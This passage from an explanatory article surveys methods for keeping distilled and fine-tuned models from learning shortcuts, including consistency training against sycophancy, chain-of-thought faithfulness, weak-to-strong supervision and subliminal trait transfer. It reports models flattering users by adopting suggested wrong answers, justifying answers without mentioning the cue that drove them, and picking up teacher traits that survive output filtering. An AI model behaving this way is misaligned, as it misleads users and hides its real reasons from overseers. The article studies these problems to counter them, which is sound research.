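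A known shortcut can be an exception if it only partly determines the answer. Niu and Zhang trained BERT to find answers in short passages, using only examples in which the answer was in the first sentence. When the answer was in a later sentence, a model trained the ordinary way found exactly the right words 11.0% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the debiased teacher and 72.1% for its student. The bias-only part of the teacher already accounts for where answers usually are, so training doesn't reward the main part for favoring the first sentence. The main part must still learn to use the question to find the right words within that sentence, and this skill also works on later sentences.

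## How are language models taught to ignore misleading cues?

In a language model, the shortcut can be a few words in the prompt. Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds "I think the answer is B". The remark contains no evidence, but many models then choose B more often, even when it's wrong. Researchers call this tendency to go along with a user's views sycophancy.

A language model can be trained to answer a question containing a misleading remark as it would without the remark, since a remark is easier to remove from text than a lake is from a photograph. This method, called consistency training, can greatly reduce the influence of the cue used in training, and sometimes of other cues. But it may reduce the influence of correct hints as much as that of wrong ones.

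A model's written reasoning often doesn't reveal that a cue influenced its answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which cues pointing to wrong answers lowered accuracy on hard reasoning tasks by up to 36 percentage points. The models justified the wrong answers without mentioning the cues.

### The model as its own teacher

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced this form of consistency training. It has three steps:

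1. Give the model a question without a cue, and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a remark to the question that suggests one of the answers, chosen at random.
3. Train the model to produce the recorded reasoning and answer when the remark is present.

If $x$ is the neutral prompt, $\tilde x$ the prompt with the cue and $y$ the recorded response, the loss is

$$L=-\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,\tilde x\big),\qquad y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x)$$

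Here $p_0$ is the model before training, $p_\theta$ is the model during training, and $t$ is the position of each token (a word or part of a word) in the response. If the model answered A without the cue, and the cue lowers the probability of A to 40%, the loss on that token is 0.92 nats. The loss falls to 0.05 nats once the probability is back to 95%.

The method needs no correct labels, and it can produce any number of conflicting examples, because a remark suggesting a wrong answer can be added to any question. Chua and colleagues chose the suggestions at random so that some would be right. If every suggestion were wrong, the model could learn another shortcut, which is to avoid whatever the user proposes.

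They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 such examples, half with written reasoning, and added 10,000 general instructions to preserve its other abilities. The remarks had 64 different wordings and appeared at various places in the prompt. They also trained a control model on its own answers to prompts without cues.

The main measure, the biased reasoning rate, is how much more often the model gives a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it. If the model chooses B on 10% of neutral prompts and 33% of prompts that suggest B, the rate is 23%. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order cues, the table instead shows how often the model changed its answer. All the test questions came from datasets that weren't used in training.

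| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Black squares beside the right answers in earlier examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Wrong answer already entered as the model's own | 33% | 32% | 25% |
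| Earlier bets whose outcomes matched their expected value | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Chua and colleagues report reductions of 86% for the trained cue and 37% on average for the others. About a third of each reduction also appeared in the control model, so the cues account for only part of the benefit. When training used only one wording of the remark, the average reduction on the other cues dropped to 20%.

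The method did little to stop arguments for a wrong answer from misleading the model. Chua and colleagues suspect that such arguments lead the model to copy faulty reasoning steps, whereas most other cues only draw it towards one option. The training also did not make the model more consistent across different phrasings of the same question. The model seems to have learned to ignore certain kinds of added text, which is much narrower than learning to rely only on the question.

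Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 62.9% before training to 61.5% after. On tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake deliberately, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

### Matching activations instead of answers

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that matches the model's internal activations. Their loss is

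$$L=\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\,\big\lVert h_{t,\ell}(\tilde x)-h^{0}_{t,\ell}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_{t,\ell}$ is the list of numbers that the model computes for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $h^0$ comes from the model before training. The average covers only the text after the cue, which is the same in both prompts. Matching all positions made training unstable.

In a preliminary experiment on what perfect matching might achieve, Irpan and colleagues ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on prompts with a cue and replaced its activations with those from the neutral prompts. The share of questions on which it avoided the suggested wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%. Replacing the activations at just one layer raised the share only to 65%.

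They then trained five models and tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects:

| Model | Avoids the wrong suggestion: untrained | Matching activations | Matching outputs | MMLU accuracy without cues: untrained | Matching activations | Matching outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
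| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

Matching activations and matching outputs worked about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, matching activations had no clear effect on sycophancy and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while matching outputs gave a gain of 3.2 points. Irpan and colleagues had expected activation matching either to be too difficult or to work much better.

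Matching intermediate layers made a very large difference in the X-ray experiments of Boland and colleagues. It adds little here, probably because output matching is weak when conflicting examples are missing, but consistency training creates thousands of them.

The comparison also shows the value of using the model's own answers. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic. Their study tested new questions with the same type of cue, so it doesn't show whether either method generalises to other cues.

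### Correcting the student's own responses

In ordinary consistency training, the student only ever trains on responses written without the cue. When it later meets a cue and begins a biased argument, it is in a situation that its training never covered. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this by letting the student write its own response to the prompt with the cue. A frozen copy of the original model, which receives the neutral prompt, then scores each token:

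$$\delta_t=\log p_S\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x\big)-\log p_T\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},x\big)$$

If the student gives the suggested answer a probability of 80% and the teacher gives it 10%, the penalty is $\ln 8\approx 2.1$. The penalty therefore applies to the words where the cue changed the response.

The experiments used three open models, Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b. On average, the models chose the wrong answer the user suggested 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after ordinary consistency training and 8.1% after the new version. Most of that 8.1% is probably not sycophancy, because a model sometimes picks the same wrong answer without any suggestion. The biased reasoning rate, which subtracts those cases, fell to between 1% and 3%.

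The new version also did less damage to other abilities. Ordinary consistency training lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while the new version kept them within about 7 points of the original. However, it takes more computation, because the student has to write new responses throughout training. As in the study by Irpan and colleagues, the test cues always suggested a wrong answer, so a model that had learned to distrust every suggestion would also have scored well.

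### When the user is right

A user's suggestion is sometimes real evidence, and how much it should count depends on how often users are right. Suppose a model gives options A, B, C and D probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and a user suggests B. If users name the correct option with probability $r$ and otherwise pick one of the other three at random, the updated probability of B is

$$\frac{0.2\,r}{0.2\,r+0.8\,(1-r)/3}$$

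If users are right 80% of the time, a user's suggestion of B raises the probability that B is correct from 20% to 75%, so the model should change its answer to B. If users are right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, the probability stays at 20%. Ignoring the suggestion is the best policy only in the second case, which is the one reproduced by training with random suggestions.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested how this kind of training affects a model's response to correct suggestions. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,213 questions with four methods. Two were the output matching and activation matching described above. The third matches attention patterns, meaning how much each position in the text draws on the others. The fourth rewards the model for giving the suggested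 answer about as often with the cue as without it. The suggestion was correct for 20% of the training questions.

All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but the models also followed correct suggestions less often, by about as much. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the model answered wrongly by itself, then suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion on more than half of these questions. Training reduced both rates by nearly the same amount, with the drop for correct suggestions ranging from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

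This test is harsh in one respect, because a model that can't answer a question on its own has little basis for telling a good suggestion from a bad one. But correct suggestions are also most useful in those cases, and the training removes much of that benefit.

Gupta and colleagues then changed the training targets to account for whether the user's suggestion was correct. One version assumed the user was right with a fixed probability, much as in the calculation above, and another used the correct labels. Neither made the models selective about which suggestions they followed. Both mostly weakened the effect of consistency training, so the models followed both correct and wrong suggestions more than they did after the ordinary version.

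Wang and colleagues (2026), cited by Gupta and colleagues, found more promising evidence. They used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with suggestions that were correct half the time. The resulting models kept their performance when the suggestion was right. But this method requires correct labels, which consistency training was designed to avoid needing.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, where pressure from a user changes a model's right answer to a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, where it changes a wrong answer to a right one. Evaluations should count both, because a method that reduces both makes the model less likely to change its answers under pressure, and whether that is an improvement depends on how often its users are right.

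### Where the cue appears in the prompt

Gupta and colleagues always put the training cue before the question. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, matching activations or attention patterns removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Output matching made Llama slightly worse than before training. Activation matching may have helped so little partly because its loss covers only text after the cue.

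Varying the cue's position during output matching extended the benefit to cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the front. Output matching also barely reduced Llama's response to other types of cue, whereas Chua and colleagues found a 37% reduction. Their training data was larger and more varied, and half of it included written reasoning, while Gupta and colleagues asked for a single letter.

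Writing out their reasoning gives language models some protection against misleading cues. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that, on tasks with objective answers, this reasoning made models less likely to choose a wrong option that the user claimed to like. When the user instead challenged the model's first answer, the effect varied between models.

Gupta and colleagues also studied a small set of attention heads through which cues influence the answer. After consistency training, they reset these heads to the values they have on a neutral prompt, which corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had therefore weakened the cues' influence, but cues could still affect the answer through these heads.

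### Wrong answers and unknown cues

Consistency training teaches a model to repeat its neutral answer whether or not that answer is correct. In the data that Gupta and colleagues used, the user suggested the right answer to 239 questions. Gemma's neutral answer was wrong on 144 of them, so the training taught the model to keep those mistakes. Han and colleagues note that their method adds no new knowledge and depends on a prompt that gets the teacher to answer well.

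The neutral prompt may also fail to produce neutral behaviour. In a 2026 paper cited by Gupta and colleagues, Africa and Mani applied consistency training to models that were already sycophantic and found that it made them more sycophantic.

Someone must also know the cue well enough to write prompts with and without it. This is easy for "I think the answer is B" but impossible for the order of the options, because a list always has some order. Writing such prompts is also hard when nobody suspects the cue. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for realistic influences that models don't mention, including demographic details. It suggests that such influences may be more deeply embedded in a model than artificial cues, and less likely to appear in its written reasoning.

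### Reasoning that the answer doesn't use

Consistency training often uses written reasoning as its target, on the assumption that the reasoning leads to the answer. That assumption can fail when a small model learns from a larger model's reasoning. Usually, the large model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the small model learns to reproduce that reasoning followed by the answer. Because the small model still has the question as input when it predicts the answer, it can learn to predict the answer directly from the question and ignore the reasoning.

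Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, describe two signs that a student model is relying on a spurious link between question and answer. The student may give a wrong answer after correct reasoning, or the right answer after faulty reasoning. They attribute this partly to training on teacher reasoning that adds nothing to the question or doesn't support the answer.

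*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) supports this explanation with synthetic multi-step problems. A model can work out each step from the previous one, which requires one operation, or skip a step, which requires two. When both routes are about equally accurate, training tends to favour the simpler, step-by-step route. Noise in the written steps makes that route less accurate, and in the paper's experiments, low noise was critical for getting models to use their reasoning.

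Xie and colleagues' remedy, CoPeD, gives the student two tasks. In the first, the student receives a question and produces correct reasoning, the phrase "the rationale is right" and the answer. In the second, it receives a question with faulty reasoning, marked as wrong, and must correct the reasoning. CoPeD treats reasoning as correct if it led the teacher to the right answer.

Because some of those labels are wrong, CoPeD also gives each example in the first task a weight:

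$$w_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{L_r+L_a+|L_r-L_a|}{\tau}\right)$$

$L_r$ and $L_a$ are the student's losses on the reasoning and the answer, and $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. The weight depends only on the larger loss, because the two losses and their absolute difference always add up to twice the larger one. Xie and colleagues nevertheless describe the last term, the absolute difference, as a measure of how well the reasoning and the answer fit together. The weighting favours examples that the student already does well on, which can include questions whose answers it has learned to guess.

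GPT-3.5-Turbo served as the teacher for students trained on reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives accuracy on new questions from the same tasks and average accuracy over four other benchmarks. CasCoD is an earlier remedy that teaches the reasoning and the answer in two separate steps.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, same tasks | Llama 2 7B, other benchmarks | Mistral 7B, same tasks | Mistral 7B, other benchmarks |
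|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 58.5% | 40.7% | 72.5% | 48.9% |
| CasCoD | 60.2% | 47.3% | 70.5% | 59.4% |
| CoPeD | 69.8% | 48.7% | 75.2% | 57.7% |

The other benchmarks are the better test, because a shortcut from question to answer learned on one set of tasks should fail on another. CoPeD clearly beat ordinary distillation on those benchmarks, but it was only 1.4 points ahead of CasCoD on Llama and was 1.7 behind on Mistral. Its largest lead over CasCoD was on the training tasks, where a shortcut could still work. Xie and colleagues also compared five values of $\tau$ on the test questions, and the 69.8% is the best result. The other four gave between 64.8% and 69.2%.

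Xie and colleagues also asked two language models to judge whether the students' reasoning supported their answers. They judged that it did in 74.2% of cases with ordinary distillation and 81.2% with CoPeD, compared with 86.8% for the teacher. The reasoning and answers therefore matched more often with CoPeD, but the students may not have used the reasoning to reach their answers, since a sycophantic model's reasoning also supports its answer. A more direct test would change a step in the student's reasoning and check whether its answer changes accordingly.

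### Removing distracting words

Another remedy deals with words in the question that distract the student. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, use a much larger teacher to find them:

1. Select questions that the teacher answers correctly and the student doesn't.
2. Measure how strongly each model's loss responds to a small change in each token.
3. Mark tokens to which the student is sensitive and the teacher is not, and keep those whose removal leads both models to the right answer.
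4. Remove one run of marked tokens at a time, and train the student to match the teacher on both the full question and the shortened one.

In one word problem about trading fruit and vegetables, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model responded mainly to the sentence that gave the exchange rate, while a 1-billion-parameter student was sensitive to text throughout the problem.

The training loss is

$$L=\lambda\,D\big(p_T(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid X)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,D\big(p_T(\cdot\mid X\setminus A)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid X\setminus A)\big)$$

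where $X$ is the full question, $A$ is the removed text and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The best version also removes distracting tokens from earlier parts of the written response.

| Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks | Before distillation | Plain distillation | With distracting tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.0% | 33.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.3% | 50.3% | 53.2% |
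| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 42.9% | 60.4% | 62.5% |

The average gain over plain distillation is 2.3 points. Guo and colleagues report 2.41, which matches the average if you use the better of their two versions on each benchmark. The gain on coding tasks was similar. Removing the same number of tokens at random made students worse than plain distillation on two of the three maths benchmarks, so the benefit depends on which tokens are removed and doesn't come only from extra training examples.

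It's less clear that the students learned to ignore distractions. The second term of the loss gives teacher and student the same shortened question, so the student practises without the distracting words. Consistency training instead gives the student the text with the distraction and trains it to answer as it would have without the distraction. Guo and colleagues show one example in which their student pays more attention to the important words, but their main tests use ordinary maths and coding problems. They don't measure how the student's answers change when someone adds misleading text.

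## Can a student become less biased than its teacher?

A student can become less biased than its teacher if the teacher is right on most examples where the shortcut conflicts with the correct label, and something stops the student from reproducing the teacher's mistakes. Otherwise the student tends to copy the shortcut and may rely on it even more than the teacher does. Some of Cheng and colleagues' student models correctly answered examples that robust teachers got wrong, but it is harder to improve on a teacher that relies on the shortcut.

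Suppose a biased teacher labels a new set of bird photographs, half with backgrounds that align with the bird's class and half with backgrounds that conflict with it. The teacher is right on 95% of the aligned photographs and 60% of the conflicting ones. A rule that uses only the bird would match 77.5% of the teacher's labels, while a rule that uses only the background would match 67.5%. A student choosing between the two rules would therefore fit the labels better by using the bird. It would then label every photograph correctly, although the teacher mislabels 22.5% of them.

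Aligned photographs favour neither rule, so the bird rule's lead comes entirely from the conflicting ones:

$$\text{lead}=c\,(2a-1)$$

Here $c$ is the share of conflicting photographs and $a$ is the teacher's accuracy on them. More conflicting photographs help the student if $a$ is 60%, but make the background rule more attractive if $a$ is 30%. In the second case, the background rule leads by 20 points when $c$ is 50%.

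Real students can learn more than two rules, including the teacher's own mixture of bird and background, which fits the labels best. A student can improve on the teacher only if something keeps it from learning that mixture, such as features that can't easily express it or a training objective that rewards something besides copying.

### Self-training on unlabelled data

In self-training, a model labels new data and then trains on its own labels. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proved that this can remove a model's reliance on a spurious feature under certain conditions. The model first learns from labelled source data in which the feature predicts the label, then self-trains on unlabelled target data in which the feature is unrelated to the true label.

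Their model gives each example a score

$$w^\top x=w_1^\top x_1+w_2^\top x_2$$

where $x_1$ is the core feature, $x_2$ is the spurious one, and the sign of the score is the answer. In the target data, $x_2$ is random noise with an average of zero. Training minimises

$$L(w)=\mathbb{E}\,e^{-|w^\top x|}$$

This loss stands in for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and is low whenever the model is confident, whether or not it is right. After each step, the algorithm rescales the weight vector to length 1 so that the model can't reduce the loss just by making every score larger. Chen and colleagues show that the procedure is equivalent to relabelling the data after every step, with the previous version of the model as the teacher.

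Nothing in the loss tells the model which feature is spurious. To see why $w_2$ can still shrink, suppose the background adds 1 to the score of half the photographs and subtracts 1 from the others:

| Score from the bird alone | Average loss with the background | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.00007 | 0.00005 |

At a score of 2, the background raises the average loss, because a drop in confidence increases the loss more than an equal gain reduces it. Training on such photographs therefore reduces the weight on the background. At a score of 0, the background gives the model a confident answer where it would otherwise have none, so training increases that weight.

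High accuracy at the start is therefore not enough to ensure that self-training reduces the model's reliance on the background. If 99 photographs have a score of 10 and one has a score of 0, removing the background would lower the loss on the 99 by about 0.002 in total but raise it by 0.63 on the other one. Self-training therefore makes the model rely more on the background, even though the model is right on at least 99% of the photographs.

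Chen and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the core feature forms well-separated clusters that are neither too wide nor too narrow, which guarantees enough examples with moderate confidence. The starting model must also be reasonably accurate on the target data and not rely too heavily on the spurious feature. Under these assumptions, self-training reduces the length of $w_2$ to any small value $\epsilon$ in a number of steps that grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. For a finite dataset, the guarantee requires a number of unlabelled examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving $\epsilon$ requires 16 times as many.

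Experiments tested the idea on neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. In the CelebA test, the networks had to predict gender, which hair colour matched perfectly in the source data but not in the target data. The other tests used digits whose colour predicted the label only in the source data.

| Accuracy on target data | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81% | 88% |
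| Coloured digits, two classes | 94% | 96% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes, 95% correlation | 82% | 91% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes, 97% correlation | 72% | 67% |

The last row shows the kind of failure the theory predicts. A slightly stronger correlation made the starting model worse, and self-training then reinforced its mistakes. Someone with no labels for the target data would have trouble telling in advance which of the last two results to expect.

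Chen and colleagues also checked whether self-training worked for the reason they gave. On the two-class digits, it corrected 349 of 10,000 test predictions. In 271 of those cases, the model's average score for the digit's shape had become stronger and colour affected the score less, as the theory predicts. But self-training also turned 86 correct predictions into wrong ones.

### Strong students of weak teachers

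In self-training, the teacher and student are versions of the same model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead had a small language model teach a much larger one, as a test case for a future in which people would have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

They trained the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

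$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{large model trained on correct labels}-\text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 70%, the student 80% and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the large model.

Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model taught it. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Recovery was usually only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot response people would prefer. Burns and colleagues think students can outperform their teachers because a large pretrained model already represents much of what the task requires, so the weak labels only have to show it which task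 to do.

The students still copied some of their teachers' mistakes, since many agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must share errors on at least 10% of examples. Larger students agreed less with their teachers' errors. When a student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that the teacher must be accurate and have well-calibrated confidence, and that the student must not train on its labels for too long.

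Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they differ from the teacher's. With the largest size difference between teacher and student, this raised the median recovery on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term is closely related to minimising entropy, so it probably carries the risk that Chen and colleagues found. A student whose confident answers already follow a shortcut would rely on it more.

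The teachers in this study made mistakes mainly because they were small. A large student may have no simple way to reproduce such mistakes, but it can easily reproduce a rule like "water means waterbird".

### Matching the mix of examples

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers and students trained on data with a shortcut. The share of conflicting examples can differ between the teacher's labelled data ($\eta_\ell$), the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student ($\eta_u$) and the test data ($\eta_t$). The paper's theory predicts how these shares affect each model's error.

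In the simplest case, teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways and there is plenty of unlabelled data. The errors are then proportional to

$$\text{teacher: } p_T+m(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\qquad\text{student: } 1+m(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$$

Here $m$ measures how far apart the groups are, and $p_T$, which is at least 2, measures how complicated the teacher's representation of them is. With $p_T=2$, $m=10$ and an evenly mixed test set, the formulas give:

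| Conflicting share, labelled data | Conflicting share, unlabelled data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.03 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 4.03 | 3.03 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.00 | 3.03 |

The student does best when its unlabelled data has the same mix of groups as the teacher's labelled data, even if both are heavily biased. The teacher's errors are smallest around the average mix of its own training data, much as a fitted line is most reliable near the middle of its points. A student that can't represent how those errors differ between groups learns their average over the unlabelled data, which is smallest when the two mixes match. If the teacher and student represent the groups more similarly, the student can copy more of the group-specific errors, and its advantage shrinks.

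The last row's finding that a mismatch makes the student worse than its teacher is less certain than the benefit of matching. Liu and colleagues define the group feature as having two clusters, one for each group, but their formula appears to treat it as a single cluster around the average. With two clusters, the student's error in the last row is 1.58, below the teacher's 2.00. Matched proportions still work best in this simple case.

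The theory also describes a rather mild kind of bias, in which the teacher makes mistakes because its labels are few and noisy. With unlimited labels it would make none, however rare the conflicting examples were. The theory does not describe a teacher that relies on the background because the background is easier to learn.

The experiments are therefore better evidence. Liu and colleagues paired five pretrained image networks as teachers and students and trained only the last layer of each. They used Waterbirds, ImageNet-9, face images in which gender is a shortcut for age, and cat and dog images in which indoor or outdoor scenes are the shortcut. Students of teachers trained on balanced data improved as their unlabelled data became more balanced. But students of biased teachers had the largest advantage over them when the unlabelled data was as biased as the teacher's training data, and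 more balanced data reduced that advantage. Since the teacher was the same in each case, the smaller advantage means that the students had become less accurate.

This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who recommend self-training on large and diverse datasets. But their labels change as the model improves, whereas Liu and colleagues train their students on fixed labels. If a teacher is wrong on most photographs whose background conflicts with the subject, adding more of them mostly gives the student more labels that favour the background.

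### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy for mismatched data that needs no group labels. After the student has trained on the teacher's labels, it retrains on only those examples about which it is most confident. The retraining uses the loss

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p$ is the student's probability for the teacher's label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. If the student gives the teacher's label a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 with cross-entropy and 0.99 with $q=1$, so a label that the student strongly doubts has less influence.

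Learning from Failure uses the same loss to make its biased model more biased. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss has a different effect here because the labels come from a teacher and the student sees only a confident subset. When the teacher is biased and the unlabelled data is balanced, that subset contains a smaller share of conflicting examples. The method therefore discards many of the examples that most debiasing methods emphasise, which makes sense if the teacher has labelled them wrongly.

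The top two rows below show the average relative improvement over plain weak-to-strong training. The bottom two show how many percentage points each component added to average accuracy when the teacher was biased and the unlabelled data was balanced.

| | Waterbirds | Faces | Cats and dogs | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, relative gain | 7.0% | 4.3% | 7.5% | 11.7% |
| Worst-group accuracy, relative gain | 21.1% | 3.8% | 7.7% | not defined |
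| Selecting confident examples | 4.8 points | 2.7 points | 3.4 points | 5.1 points |
| Changing the loss | 1.0 point | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. These gains are relative, so the figures are larger than they would be in percentage points. A 21% gain, for example, would raise a worst-group accuracy of 50% to about 60%. The baseline is also easy to beat, because plain weak-to-strong training does nothing about the shortcut. The comparison does not show whether correcting the teacher first would work better.

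### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far, the teacher's bias has been visible in its labels. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a student can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. The paper studied traits such as a liking for cats and didn't test whether a student learns to rely on a spurious feature. Still, people often filter a teacher's outputs before training on them, and the result suggests that filtering may not remove every trait the student could pick up.

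Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment:

1. Tell a language model that it loves a particular animal, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any response that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
3. Train a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without the instruction about the animal.
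4. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

In one version, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The effect doesn't appear for every animal or every model.

Cloud and colleagues explained it with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher's training has changed its parameters by $\Delta$. If $J$ describes how the outputs on unrelated data respond to small parameter changes, those outputs have shifted by about $J\Delta$. A student that takes one small step to match them, with squared error as the loss, changes its parameters by

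$$\epsilon J^\top J\Delta$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is $\epsilon\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2$, which can't be negative. Say the teacher's two parameters have moved by 1 and 2, and only the second affects its liking for cats. If a number output depends equally on both, matching it moves both of the student's parameters in the teacher's direction, including the one for cats.

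The theorem guarantees less than this example suggests. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only to a first step near the shared starting point. In later steps, the student may match the teacher's outputs through changes unrelated to the trait. Even for the first step, the theorem guarantees only that the student's parameters move towards the teacher's overall, not that any particular trait will change.

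### Does the student need the same starting point?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models with different origins, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats that finding. More recent experiments show that a shared origin makes transfer much stronger in this setting but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They counted a student as clearly affected if it gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

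| Teacher and student | Students clearly affected | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows come from Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and the last row pairs Pythia with OLMo, another model family. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after the student had trained long enough to damage its general language ability. When students instead matched the teacher's probabilities on text the students had written, using the same model for teacher and student gave no consistent advantage.

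Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. It also depended on the prompt. The 50.4% for wolves fell to 12.9% when they removed a standard introductory message that the student had seen in training. Tang and colleagues got transfer while training all the weights, though in a much smaller model, so the effect isn't solely due to LoRA.

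### What filtering can miss

The number experiments show that removing every visible mention of a trait doesn't always remove the trait's influence. To find what remains, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies. The random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers nearly eliminated the effect in larger models, so no single statistic seems to carry the trait in every model.

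A filter can miss even more when the student trains on soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for each next word. In another experiment, the text contained no animal names, but these probabilities still favoured them. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer, though some remained when teacher and student came from the same model. Tang and colleagues note that other words related to the animals may have carried the rest.

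A student can also acquire a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. In Nief and colleagues' tests, students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that transfer to a related trait can be stronger than transfer to the original. A test for the teacher's exact preference would miss a related one.

Deleting every mention of a shortcut from a teacher's outputs may not stop the student from learning it, particularly if the two models share an origin. The student still needs testing on examples where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

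## Would the extra information work as well without a teacher?

The extra information might often work as well without a teacher, but few studies have tested this. Most teachers are given information that competing methods lack, such as clean images, group labels or someone's judgement of altered pictures. If the student does better than those methods, the improvement could come from the teaching or from the information. When researchers gave both methods similar information, the teacher's advantage on images was usually only a few points.

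### A fair comparison

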